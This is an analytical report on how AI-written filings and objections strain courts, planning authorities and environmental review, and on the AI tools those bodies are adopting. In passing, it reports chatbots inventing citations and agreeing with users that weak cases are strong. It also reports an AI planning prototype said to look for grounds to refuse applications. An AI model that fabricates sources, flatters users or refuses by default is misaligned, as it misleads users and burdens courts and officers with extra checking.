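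The 158% rise in entries doesn't measure the rise in work, because a clerk can issue a hearing notice in a minute, while a judge may need a day for a motion. The extra activity has not visibly slowed the courts. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range. But most of the growth in entries per case came in 2025, so delays could still follow. Judges may also be spending less time on each case.

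### Did AI bring the new plaintiffs to court?

Shah and Levy don't claim to have measured AI's effect, since they had no comparison group without access to chatbots. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, a research and support organization, objects in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that nobody has shown that AI is driving litigation that would not otherwise have come to court. Consumer debt and defaults have risen, and self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession.

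Tashea is right that the studies can't count the people who wouldn't have filed without AI. But the recession is a poor explanation for the recent rise, which was 52% from 2023 to 2025. Financial trouble should also have left more defendants unable to afford a lawyer, but the number of defendants without one fell. Federal figures would miss some of these defendants, though, because many debt cases go to state courts. A local change in court practice can't explain the growth either, because all but six states exceeded their highest annual count from before 2023.

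Cohen-Sasson finds that the timing also fits a technology that people adopted gradually. The self-represented share rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 3 points a year afterwards, with no clear jump at the release itself. This pattern and the growing share of AI text in complaints make it likely that AI brought some new plaintiffs to court, but the number is still unknown.

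### Urgent applications in Germany

Schmitz and colleagues cite German social courts that largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. That figure probably refers only to urgent applications, in which a claimant asks for a provisional order because a normal lawsuit would take too long. *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of Sozialgericht Duisburg, which serves 2.3 million people, shows how much it matters to separate urgent applications from the total caseload.

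| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent applications | 705 | 1,080 | +53.2% |
| Ordinary lawsuits | 8,865 | 9,770 | +10.2% |
| All new cases | 9,570 | 10,850 | +13.4% |
| Judges (full-time equivalent) | 31.3 | 29.4 | −6.1% |
| New cases per judge | 306 | 369 | +20.7% |

About a third of the increase in each judge's load came from having fewer judges. In 2020 the court received 12,051 new cases, well above the 2025 figure, but it had 33.3 judges, so there were only 362 cases per judge. As at the American patent office, staffing accounts for part of the apparent surge.

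The court believes AI was a major cause of the jump in urgent applications, which began in the second half of 2025. Many came from people without lawyers, who use free chatbots because they face a language barrier or can't find a specialist. (Germany has 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law.) Their texts are often extremely long, and some rely on laws or judgments that don't exist. But the same report mentions other causes, such as a regional authority's change to how it approves assistants for children in nurseries. Most of the resulting disputes arrived as urgent applications.

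Ordinary lawsuits in Duisburg still got shorter, from an average of 14.8 months to 13.65. Urgent cases took about as long as in 2024. But the court closed fewer cases than it received, and its backlog grew by 4.4%.

Other German figures show the same gap between urgent and ordinary cases. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Justiz in BW* (2026) reports that urgent applications rose by almost 60% in Baden-Württemberg. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) shows that ordinary lawsuits in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Duisburg, rose by 9.3% in 2025 but were still 26% below their 2018 level.

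The rise has since become steeper. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) relays figures for disputes with jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income support. From January to July 2026, urgent court applications rose 125% on the year before, and lawsuits rose 19%. Organisations that support claimants blame harsh decisions by the jobcentres. That would also explain why urgent applications grew faster, since a person who loses rent support can't wait a year for a judgment.

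The success rate of urgent applications could help to separate the two explanations. It should fall if chatbots are encouraging hopeless applications, but hold steady or rise if there is a wave of unlawful decisions. In May 2026, the German government said in answer to a parliamentary question that it had no reliable figures showing a recent increase in AI-written filings (Deutscher Bundestag, *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz*, 2026).

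British evidence is weaker still. Employment tribunal claims, benefit appeals and applications for judicial review have all risen, and Schmitz and colleagues list a surge in the online service for money claims in England and Wales. None of these totals isolates the effect of AI.

### Citations to cases that don't exist

Fabricated citations create a different kind of work, because someone has to search for a judgment and establish that it doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions on such AI errors. It held more than 1,300 cases by April 2026, about 800 of them American, according to heise's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026). The number has surely grown since, and it excludes fabrications that nobody noticed or that a judge dealt with informally.

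*Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), a column about self-represented plaintiffs, reports 52 decisions in the database for February 2026, up from two for February 2025. Judges have probably become more alert to the problem over that year, so part of the increase may come from better detection.

Opposing parties bear much of the cost. In a long-running dispute over single-letter internet addresses, the law firm Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for time spent looking up invented cases and answering what the judge called "bad faith" litigation. The judge awarded a little over $66,000, the largest sanction in the database. The plaintiff appealed with a 456-page opening brief, mostly motions already filed in the lower court.

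Few cases are that extreme. A defence lawyer told Strom that claims by self-represented employees typically cost 10% to 15% more to defend than other employment claims, because the plaintiffs file more motions and demand larger settlements. Another described getting replies to filings within an hour. Both work for firms that represent defendants, and neither gave figures an outsider could check, but their accounts fit the growth in docket entries.

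Courts still rarely fine self-represented litigants over their use of AI. Strom found at least 24 in the United States who had received monetary sanctions for litigating with AI since mid-2023, more than half of them since December 2025. Self-represented litigants filed about 100,000 cases in the federal courts alone from 2023 to 2025. Unlike lawyers, they have no licence to lose. Charlotin says many of those sanctioned were already vexatious litigants (people who repeatedly file meritless cases), and that the invented citations were often only one factor in the sanctions.

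Courts sometimes reject a defective filing as a whole. KNOETZL's *Austrian Supreme Court Gives AI-generated Appeal Short Shrift* (2026) reports that Austria's Supreme Court found the first AI-generated appeal to reach it had so many invented citations that it failed to meet basic standards of legal argument. Rejecting the whole filing could save a court from answering each point, although somebody still has to read enough to see what is wrong.

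Software with access to a complete legal database could take over part of the checking, since finding out whether a cited decision exists requires no judgment. Checking that a real decision supports the argument is harder, and AI adds to that work too. Cohen-Sasson found a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words in free-form complaints with signs of AI, compared with 4.4 in others from the same period.

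### How courts use AI themselves

American federal courts have heavy caseloads, yet Shah and Levy say the judiciary's guidance prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI. The director of the courts' administrative office described a looser rule to Senator Chuck Grassley in October 2025. The director said that interim guidance issued that July permits the use of AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and recommends that users verify whatever AI produces.

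Grassley had asked about two orders that federal judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi withdrew in July 2025. The parties' lawyers had noticed serious errors in the orders, including invented quotations. Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Convenience is enough to explain why junior staff would try a chatbot, whether or not there was a backlog.

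German courts have started with narrower tasks. JANO, a tool that removes identifying details from judgments, entered regular use in the civil courts of two states in December 2025. The government says such tools already find more of these details than people working by hand. Lower Saxony is developing another tool, MAKI, to help judges analyse files and briefs in mass proceedings, where thousands of people bring similar claims. The government also says that the constitution reserves judicial power for judges, so a human must make the final decision and take responsibility for it.

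In a 2025 decision about the disclosure of documents, the British tax judge Christopher McNall gave a rare account of using AI to help review submissions. McNall said that Microsoft's Copilot had summarised the parties' papers. The judge had checked the summaries, had not used AI for legal research, and had reached the decision personally. The dispute was small and procedural and needed no hearing, which made the summaries fairly easy to check.

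Brazil uses AI on a much larger scale and has cited its caseload as a reason. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, counted about 80 million pending cases at the end of 2024. The Supreme Federal Court began work in 2018 on VICTOR, a system for sorting appeals by legal issue. In December 2024 it introduced MARIA, which drafts summaries and reports for judges to review. Brazilian lawyers also use generative AI to write petitions.

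| AI use | Stated reason | What the judge still does |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting by staff in two American chambers | Research and drafting help | Must check and approve the order |
| JANO in Germany | Saving routine work | Has already decided the case |
| MAKI in Germany | Mass proceedings | Evaluates the arguments and decides |
| Copilot in the British tax case | Efficient handling of documents | Checked the summaries and decided |
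| VICTOR and MARIA in Brazil | Heavy caseload | Reviews the output and decides |

The Brazilian and German examples support part of premise 4, since large caseloads did lead courts to develop AI tools. But Brazil started developing its VICTOR tool four years before ChatGPT, so AI-written petitions can't have been the original cause. A 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice requires human supervision and leaves judges responsible for their decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that they read more than the summary.

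Shah and Levy think the American court system will have to adjust. They suggest relaxing the limits on judges' use of AI, sending more simple cases to the magistrate judges who assist district judges, or even creating a lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. The second option would raise capacity without any AI, provided the magistrate judges have time to spare.

### More people in court, but not more success

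Nan Zhong, a software manager at Google, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son. None would take the case, so he and his son used AI to write the complaints. Zhong told Law360 Pulse that AI was "a game changer" for someone who speaks English as a second language. One lawsuit has since partly survived the university's motion to dismiss.

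Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to research cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy looked at self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, outright defeats fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

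Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. Among free-form complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with signs of AI and 53.6% of the rest. More of the AI-flagged cases also ended before the defendant answered (47.8%, compared with 39.0% of the others). Among cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases and 8.4% of the others. Only 47 flagged cases had such a judgment, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

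The gap in dismissals may be partly an artefact, because the study counts only finished cases and complaints with signs of AI became more common over time. A case filed in late 2025 can appear in the results only if it ended quickly, and cases that end quickly are often dismissed. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by using the same 180-day window for every case. Even if the gap is real, the two findings are compatible. If AI complaints made up 14% of the total and courts dismissed them 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only about one point.

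Cohen-Sasson offers several possible reasons why AI complaints might fare worse. A chatbot can supply legal language and citations more easily than the specific facts that make a claim plausible. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases, and because chatbots tend to agree with their users, people may think a poor case is strong. Any difference could also arise because newcomers do worse whoever writes the complaint. About 79% of flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others.

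The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the new plaintiffs are not mainly people too poor to pay the $405 filing fee. AI seems to have helped many people who could afford to file but not to hire a lawyer, or who, like Zhong, couldn't find one.

If the success rate stays constant, more people get something when more of them file. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Judges therefore dealt with roughly two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement. Whether the additional settlements justify the additional dismissals depends on the settlement terms, since a defendant may pay a fair sum or a token one to end a nuisance. People also value being heard even if they lose, but the hearing costs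 their opponents money too.

In Germany, the benefits of access are easier to see. About a third of the lawsuits against jobcentres that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction, often without a judgment, according to Sell's figures. But the president of the Federal Social Court has warned that AI-generated urgent applications could block the courts (Rath, 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*). Success rates may also be falling. In Saxony, claimants won 21.2% of the lawsuits that courts decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, Medienservice Sachsen reports.

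The NRV proposes to reduce the burden with an online service that guides people through an application. Asking for the relevant decision, dates and bank balance could spare the judge a long chatbot-written letter without turning anyone away. A cruder limit would keep out some people with valid claims. Even if the additional lawsuits against jobcentres succeeded only half as often as those that ended in 2025, about one in six would correct a decision about someone's basic income.

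## Planning and environmental permits

A planning authority, like a court, decides between opposing parties, in this case an applicant who wants to build something and objectors who want to stop or change it. Applicants now use AI to draft planning statements, heritage assessments and financial appraisals, according to *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026). Residents use AI to write objections, and authorities use it to process what both sides send.

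In planning, the amount officers have to read can grow even if the authority never uses AI, because applicants and objectors answer each other's submissions. *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a Midlands resident who sent more than 500 emails about one housing scheme, including a 160-page "report" attacking the developer's 35-page transport statement. If the developer replied with another 40 pages (an invented figure), the officer would have 235 pages to read on transport instead of the original 35.

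An opponent can also save the planning officer work, because a developer who spots an invented court ruling in an objection has a strong reason to point it out. But a family adding a conservatory may have no consultant to check the neighbours' letters, and if no neighbour objects, only the officer checks the text a chatbot wrote for the family's application.

Delay affects the parties differently too. A developer pays interest for each extra month, while objectors who want nothing built benefit from the wait. A long, weak objection can therefore help its author by delaying the decision, even if the officer rejects every point in it.

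### Objections for sale

Objector, the objection-writing service mentioned in the first section, launched in Britain in late 2025. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the service ranks possible objections by likely impact and charges £45 for the full set of documents if it finds valid grounds. Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?* mentions a £249 option that neighbours can fund together to object to larger schemes, and notes that a planning consultant could cost thousands. A rival, PlanningObjection.com, sells AI-generated letters for £99. According to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*, Objector's co-founder Hannah George says the service "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford a consultant.

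PlanningObjection.com has encouraged customers to recruit their neighbours. A blog post, *War of the AI NIMBY bots (I am furious!)*, quotes its sales pitch that "the more objections that a council receives, the stronger the case for rejecting".

Under English planning law, an authority must follow its development plan, the adopted policies for its area, unless other relevant planning matters justify a different decision. Traffic and loss of daylight are relevant, but the effect on a neighbour's house price generally isn't. Objections about house prices therefore add nothing to the case for refusal, even if a thousand people send them, though a single letter about a dangerous junction might decide it. An authority that refuses a scheme merely because it is unpopular risks losing an appeal and paying the applicant's costs.

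Elected councillors decide some applications, and Duck warns that a high number of comments can still influence them even if the points are weak or repetitive. Many councils also send an application to a committee once it attracts enough objections. Chris de Gruben of the consultancy Artefact told a London Assembly hearing that his firm had built "virtual planning committees" for every local authority, which let developers test a scheme against what each committee member cares about (Osley, 2026, *AI planning tool had 'personality' bent on rejecting applications*).

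One campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester in 2025. Peters describes the campaign as confirmed to be AI-driven, but doesn't identify the scheme or the organisers. If an officer spent three minutes on each letter (an invented figure), the batch would take 79 hours, or about two working weeks. According to Manchester City Council's *How to comment on a planning application*, the council refuses anonymous comments and doesn't acknowledge the rest because it receives so many.

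Repeating a point shouldn't change its weight, but officers still have to read and record each letter to find out whether it repeats others. False precedents take longer to deal with, as they do in court, because an officer can't dismiss them at a glance the way they can a complaint about house prices. Mike Kiely, who chairs the Planning Officers Society, told the London hearing that he had asked ChatGPT and Copilot to object to a house at the end of a neighbour's garden. Each wrote four or five pages that sounded good but were, in his words, "complete rubbish".

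Chatbots can also supply concerns that a resident never had. One objector accidentally sent a council their ChatGPT conversation, in which they had asked whether there was anything else to add. The chatbot suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and cumulative impact, none of which the resident seems to have raised before. Any of those points might be valid, so the officer has to consider them. But the letter no longer shows what the resident was worried about, and finding that out is one reason councils consult residents.

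### Faked letters against a nightclub

The best-known prosecution over faked objections arose from a licensing dispute rather than a planning application. The police had asked Westminster City Council to review the licence of Heaven, an LGBT nightclub in London. Many emails then arrived supporting the review, apparently from residents who found the club a nuisance. Philip Kolvin, the club's barrister, writes in Local Government Lawyer that AI had plainly written them, because they were variants of one another. A petition also arrived with over 2,000 signatures, about a quarter of which had one of four first names (Ryan, Zoe, Theo or Olivia).

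According to Kolvin, the council would not investigate and admitted all the material as evidence. The club's owner had to prove that the residents did not exist while fighting to keep the licence. 11KBW's *Heaven nightclub* reports that the councillors heard the owner's evidence and discounted the letters. On 16 April 2026 a local businessman pleaded guilty to making a false statement in two of the emails. He received a 12-month conditional discharge, which means no punishment unless he reoffends in that time, and had to pay £85 in costs.

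Mixmag's *Westminster resident pleads guilty to falsifying statements in attempt to shutter Heaven* notes that prosecutors did not bring up AI in court. They didn't need to, because the offence was making a false statement, whether or not the resident wrote every word himself. The case is a good example of one party checking another's submissions, but such checking depends heavily on the target's resources. A smaller business without a legal team might have lost its licence.

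### Guidelines written for chatbots

The Planning Advisory Service, which supports English councils, has tried to improve AI-written objections by writing guidelines for the AI platforms themselves. Councils can add details of their own local plans. Under the guidelines, chatbots should use only sources they can verify, separate fact from interpretation and opinion, and say when they can't confirm a policy or a case. They should also leave out property values and party politics, and encourage users to delete anything they don't understand. They must not encourage automated mass submissions.

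A chatbot that followed this advice would save officers a lot of checking. But the guidelines have no legal force, and a chatbot will follow them only if its developer, its user or a web search supplies them. They also do little to reduce the number of objections. The recommended length for an objection is 800 to 1,000 words, so 1,588 objections of 1,000 words each would still total about 1.6 million words.

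Planning inspectors, who decide appeals and examine major projects, rely on disclosure instead. The inspector examining H2 Teesside, a proposed hydrogen plant, asked all parties whether they had used AI in their submissions. An inspector in a Wiltshire appeal suspected that an objector had used AI without declaring it, partly because the document would have been a major undertaking even for an experienced consultant. He wrote that undeclared use would, in his view, be unreasonable behaviour. Nobody had proved that AI wrote the document, and a diligent amateur could have raised the same suspicion.

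### PlanAI and Extract

Councils also consult the public on local plans, which set the policies for future applications. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool built PlanAI to summarise the responses, using a language model trained on 15 years of Cambridge consultations. It assigns each comment, or part of one, to a policy or chapter, then summarises the comments on each. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) reports that PlanAI summarised three small consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand.

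Five other authorities then tried the tool, with time savings of around 90%, but MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) also describes problems. In Greenwich the tool attached some comments to the wrong policies, and overlapping policies made this worse. Some early reports did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few. Redacting personal details, formatting data and rerunning the tool took some authorities two to three weeks.

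That preparation could use up most of the time saved. If summarising by hand takes 20 working days and PlanAI cuts this to two, but preparation adds 10 to 15, the team finishes only three to eight days sooner. The saving would be larger if the manual method needed the same redaction. Greenwich had three months to process 3,000 comments and revise its plan, so even a few days would be useful.

MHCLG does not say how many points PlanAI missed, which was also the main gap in the evidence on Consult, the central government tool. In Greater Cambridge, people who respond online see an AI summary of their comment and can correct it before they submit. This is a sensible safeguard because they know better than any official what they meant. Respondents can also opt out of AI summarising. About 5% did so in a recent consultation, and officers analysed their responses by hand.

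The Extract tool turns scanned documents and old maps into data that a computer can search. Planning officers have to know which local rules cover a site to judge an application, and many of those rules exist only in such documents and maps. Extract has been free to every English planning authority since June 2026, according to MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026).

An early announcement, the UK government's *Experimental AI could help councils meet housing targets by digitising records*, said Extract does in 40 seconds what takes a planner one to two hours, a cut of about 99%. After trials with 20 authorities, the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* put the expected saving for the average council at around 255 hours out of more than 500, or about half. The saving may be smaller because of the work around each conversion, such as finding the documents and checking the results.

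Neither tool decides anything about a particular building. An error in Extract could still affect a decision, for example by leaving a house outside a conservation area, but officers can check the boundary against the original map. They would find it harder to notice that a summary had left out a good argument.

### The prototype for routine applications

PlanAssist is more directly involved in planning decisions. It triages householder applications, such as those for extensions and loft conversions, finds the policies and constraints that apply, and gives the planning officer an initial assessment. Householder applications make up nearly 70% of the roughly 350,000 planning applications in England each year. Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British company Faculty are developing the tool under an £8.2 million government contract, and trials began in May 2026 with planners from Barnet,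 Camden and Dorset.

Ministers promise that a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) adds that officers will still balance competing considerations and judge the effect on people's homes, "and that will not change". But the contract notice, quoted by Dezeen, an architecture magazine, lists "evaluating planning balance" and "decision reasoning" among the processes for AI to automate. The notice also mentions instant decisions for straightforward applications.

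Both descriptions could be true if the tool drafts the balancing and an officer then accepts or changes it. How much the officer still decides would depend on whether they would notice a bad draft. An officer who has read only the draft and the drawings might not realise that an extension would block the only window in the neighbour's kitchen, which a visit could have shown them.

Kiely told the hearing about a system built by a California-based company he had advised, which had bid for the government contract. He saw the system process three or four applications, and said its "personality" was to look for a problem and treat it as a reason to refuse. The company assured him that the system would learn. Kiely didn't say that the system was PlanAssist, and three or four applications are too few to establish a bias.

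A bias towards approval would be harder to see. English authorities approve about nine in ten householder applications, so a tool that recommended approval every time would match about 90% of past decisions. Camden gave the project about 100 recently decided applications to help with development. If they were typical, only about ten were refusals. Matching seven of those instead of nine would lower the overall score by only about two percentage points, but the tool would have recommended approving two more applications that the council refused, which would matter a lot to the neighbours.

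### Environmental review in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires American federal agencies to study environmental effects before they build, fund or permit a project. Routine actions can qualify for a standing exemption. For other actions, the agency writes an environmental assessment or, if significant effects are likely, a much longer environmental impact statement. NEPA doesn't prohibit harmful projects, but opponents can sue if the agency failed to examine a harm or an alternative properly. Agencies have responded by writing very long statements.

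Objectors can use AI to look for gaps in those statements and write comments on them. Schmitz and colleagues list comments on German environmental assessments among the surges they describe, and report that authorities there dismissed responses in batches. An American agency can also group similar comments, but it runs a legal risk if it misses an important point in one of them, much as it does with comments on a proposed regulation.

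Since 2023, NEPA has allowed the applicant to prepare the environmental assessment or impact statement under the agency's supervision. The agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for it. A mining company could therefore use AI to draft the government's analysis of the company's mine, and an agency short of staff could use AI to check the draft. Objectors to the mine would then have the strongest reason of anyone involved to read the whole document closely.

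Invented references would be a serious fault in such a document, because its conclusions rest on the studies it cites. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a White House commission's report on children's health cited several studies that don't exist. As with court citations, checking that a study exists is easier than judging whether it supports the claim. For example, it takes a biologist to judge whether a study of trout supports a claim about salmon.

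The White House's Council on Environmental Quality published its *Permitting Technology Action Plan* in the same month. Much of the plan covers groundwork, such as common data standards that let agencies exchange records about a project. It also calls for automated screening of applications and for tools that compile and analyse comments.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research centre, is developing tools called PermitAI. Its researchers have gathered past environmental reviews from many agencies into one collection, so that an official assessing a transmission line can find out how others treated similar ones. Another tool sorts public comments. In a 2024 test by the laboratory, language models answered questions about impact statements more accurately when software first picked out the relevant passages than when they received the full document. They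 were better at closed questions than at ones that required solving a problem. Current models are far stronger, but the test did not measure whether agencies finished impact statements sooner.

Nuclear licensing involves even more paperwork. A developer has to show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that a reactor design is safe, in documents that can run to thousands of pages. In July 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use Microsoft's AI to assemble engineering and safety reports for these applications from existing material, with people checking the results. The NRC is trying AI for its own reviews. It bills applicants for its staff's hours, so unlike someone objecting to a planning application in England, a developer who submits a bloated AI-written report may have to pay for the time spent reading it.

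### Faster tasks and faster decisions

Nearly all the published results concern the time that one task takes, while most of the forecasts concern how long an applicant will wait.

| Tool | Result reported from tests | Forecast or aim |
|---|---|---|
| PlanAI | 18.5 hours of summarising cut to 16 minutes; about 90% saved in five more areas | Faster local plans |
| Extract | Early tests: 40 seconds instead of one to two hours per document | 255 hours saved per average council |
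| PlanAssist | Up to 58% less officer time on key tasks | Decisions in four weeks instead of eight |

Larter and Thacker (2026), who work for Google DeepMind, report in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* that assessment times for householder applications fell by "up to" 58%. According to Osley, the government described a 58% cut in the time officers spend on key tasks. Neither figure measures how long homeowners wait for a decision. In October 2026 Camden said its officers had not yet used the tool on any live application in the borough, so it cannot have sped up any decisions there.

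Reducing the time an officer spends on an application doesn't shorten the applicant's wait by the same proportion. If, for illustration, an officer spends five hours on the key tasks for an extension, a 58% cut saves just under three hours of an eight-week process. Neighbours normally have 21 days to comment, and the council can't decide until that period ends. A four-week decision would therefore leave one week beyond the comment period. Even if MHCLG achieved its long-term goal of "near instant processing", decisions could not be near-instant unless the government also shortened the comment period.

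The saving could still help a great deal in an overloaded office. MHCLG estimates that householder and similar applications make up around 70% of a planning officer's workload. If the key tasks take half of that time (also an invented figure), cutting them by 58% would free about 20% of the office's capacity. The queueing arithmetic in the first section shows how much that can reduce a long backlog. But councils would have to keep their staff to get this benefit. Benali Hamdache, an Assembly member and Islington councillor, told the hearing that when he asked his planning department how it hoped to spend extra income from planning fees, it answered "technology rather than people".

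PlanAssist is due to expand to 15 councils, and the government intends to offer it to every council in England by the end of 2027. If some councils start months before others, researchers could learn more from the trials by comparing how waiting times, refusals and successful appeals change in each group.

American waiting times will be harder to interpret, because the rules have changed along with the technology. Congress set deadlines and page limits for NEPA reviews in 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies over what a review must cover. In May 2025, the Interior Department finished its environmental review of the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah in 11 days, under emergency procedures it had adopted the month before. The NRC completed its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 it had originally scheduled.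 Early talks with the developer and political pressure for speed could explain the faster review without any contribution from AI.

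## Whether AI review brings still more submissions

By making submissions easier to write, AI can increase their number even if the review body never uses it. Premise 5 is the further claim that AI review itself attracts more AI-written submissions, which then increase the need for AI review. This could happen in three ways. Faster decisions could make submitting more attractive, less accurate review could encourage people with weak cases to try, and people who write without AI could start using it because their rivals have.

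### How much growth cancels the gain

Suppose a body receives 1,000 files a month, each takes three hours to review, and its staff have 3,000 hours. If AI cuts the review time to two hours, the same staff can handle 1,500 files. A 50% rise in volume uses up that gain. At 1,600 files the staff would need 3,200 hours, and the body, which used to keep up, would fall behind by 100 files a month.

The growth that cancels a saving is

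hours per file before ÷ hours per file after − 1.

A body that cuts the time it spends on each file by 10% can handle only 11% more files, while one that halves that time can handle twice as many.

The AI tool may still have helped even if the body is worse off than before. If easier writing would have brought 1,600 files anyway, the body would have been 1,800 hours short without the tool, instead of 200 hours short with it. The loop includes only the files that arrive because the body uses AI.

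The loop continues only if each 1% of extra capacity attracts more than 1% more files. If it attracts 0.4%, the 50% rise in capacity brings 200 more files and leaves staff with 600 spare hours. If it attracts 1.2%, 600 more files arrive, and the body has to raise its capacity by another 6.7%. That increase brings 8% more files, and raising capacity by 8% to handle them brings another 9.6%.

### Faster decisions

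A long wait deters some people from submitting, so if AI review shortens the wait, some of them should submit after all. Their submissions may lengthen the wait again. But if the shorter wait is all that draws them, they can't push it back to its old length, because they would then have no reason to submit.

Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, prove a version of this for a journal that authors can leave for another outlet. If AI speeds up review and changes nothing else, the wait never ends up longer than before. It can if AI also makes publication in the journal worth more, since authors will then put up with more delay.

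Their general condition allows for submissions that rise for any reason. AI shortens review only if

capacity gained + submissions screened out > extra submissions that still need a person.

In the example, the body could handle 500 more files, but submissions rose by 600. If the tool also turned back a tenth of all files, only 1,440 of the 1,600 would reach the staff, who would need 2,880 hours and could keep up. Screening can also deter people from submitting work they expect the tool to catch. Screening works less well on papers that are technically sound but trivial. Bichler and Gopal cite evidence that such papers made up much of the surge at the journal *Organization Science*, where submissions rose by about 42% after ChatGPT's release.

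Faster decisions can also reduce the number of submissions. The immigrants who filed Vermont's surge of lawsuits would have had nothing to sue over if the immigration service had been quicker, and German claimants would have less need to file urgent applications if ordinary lawsuits took less time. An objector who mainly wants to delay construction gains less if the council answers within days.

### Less accurate review

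The best-known model of how errors attract submissions comes from Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, which *PLOS Biology* published in 2026 as *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. Authors in the model have a rough idea of how good their papers are. They submit to a leading journal if

chance of acceptance × value of publication ≥ cost of submitting.

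Suppose publication is worth five times the burden of submitting, so an author needs at least a 20% chance of acceptance to make submitting worthwhile. If careful reviewers would accept a weak paper 10% of the time, its author sends it elsewhere. If reviewers are overloaded and the chance rises to 25%, the author submits. This adds to the reviewers' load, so they make more mistakes, and even weaker papers become worth submitting.

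Bergstrom and Gross show that this feedback enlarges any initial rise in submissions and makes a temporary surge last longer. In principle it could continue until everyone submits everything, but they think this is unlikely under reasonable assumptions. In an interview published by the University of Washington, they said peer review "isn't going to suddenly collapse".

More accurate review, by contrast, lowers a weak paper's chances of acceptance, so the author doesn't submit it and reviewers have more time for the rest. AI could therefore raise or lower the number of submissions, depending on whether it makes review less or more accurate.

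*AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral* (Liu and Tan, 2026) extends the model to compare these possibilities. In this version, reviewers make more errors once submissions exceed their capacity. As submitting gets easier, volume rises gradually and then jumps to a point where almost everyone submits.

| Scenario | Cost of submitting | Basic review error | Authors who submit | Average quality of accepted papers |
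|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.20 | 0.06 | 53% | 0.447 |
| Much cheaper writing, slightly worse review | 0.08 | 0.07 | 99.9% | 0.346 |
| Cheaper writing, better review | 0.14 | 0.04 | 70% | 0.422 |
| Slightly cheaper writing, much better review | 0.18 | 0.02 | 46% | 0.481 |

Once the model has collapsed, even doubling the reviewers' capacity doesn't restore it, but roughly halving their basic error can. So a tool that only speeds up reading may do little to stop the loop at a review body, while one that helps staff tell good cases from bad could interrupt it.

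Liu and Tan did not fit their numbers to any real journal or conference, and both scenarios with better review assume that the cost of submitting stays well above its lowest level. As that cost falls, accurate review deters people less. In the earlier example, if submitting cost 0.05 units instead of 1, an author would need only a 1% chance of acceptance to make it worthwhile, so reviewers would have to reject weak papers more than 99% of the time to discourage people from submitting them. The cost never falls to zero, though, because authors still lose time waiting for an answer.

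The model also doesn't show that AI has to judge the papers. Liu and Tan's examples of tools that improve accuracy include better matching of papers to reviewers and more structured scoring forms, which both leave the judgement to people.

Bichler and Gopal describe a different form of sudden collapse. The value of publishing in a journal depends on how much of what it accepts is genuine, so genuine authors leave if reviewers accept too much junk, and their departure further reduces the journal's credibility. In one numerical example, reviewers accept junk as often as real work. Of every 100 genuine authors, 97 submit when the journal receives 10 junk papers, and 73 submit when it receives 40. At about 68 junk papers, 29 still submit, but with slightly more, none do. They don't return if the junk later decreases a little, because no genuine author wants to return alone. Total submissions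 may fall in such a collapse, so this danger differs from an endless rise in volume.

### Keeping up with rivals

Competition can spread AI use among submitters even when reviewers don't use it. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists rated working papers higher after language editing and were more willing to recommend them for a conference. The editing may have made the papers' contributions easier to see. Even so, an author competing for a fixed number of places had a reason to get the same help. AI review adds to this pressure only if the tool favours AI-assisted writing more than a human reader would.

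The pressure also has a limit, because it stops raising the AI share once everyone who feels disadvantaged has adopted AI. Volume keeps growing only if the new users also submit more often or at greater length.

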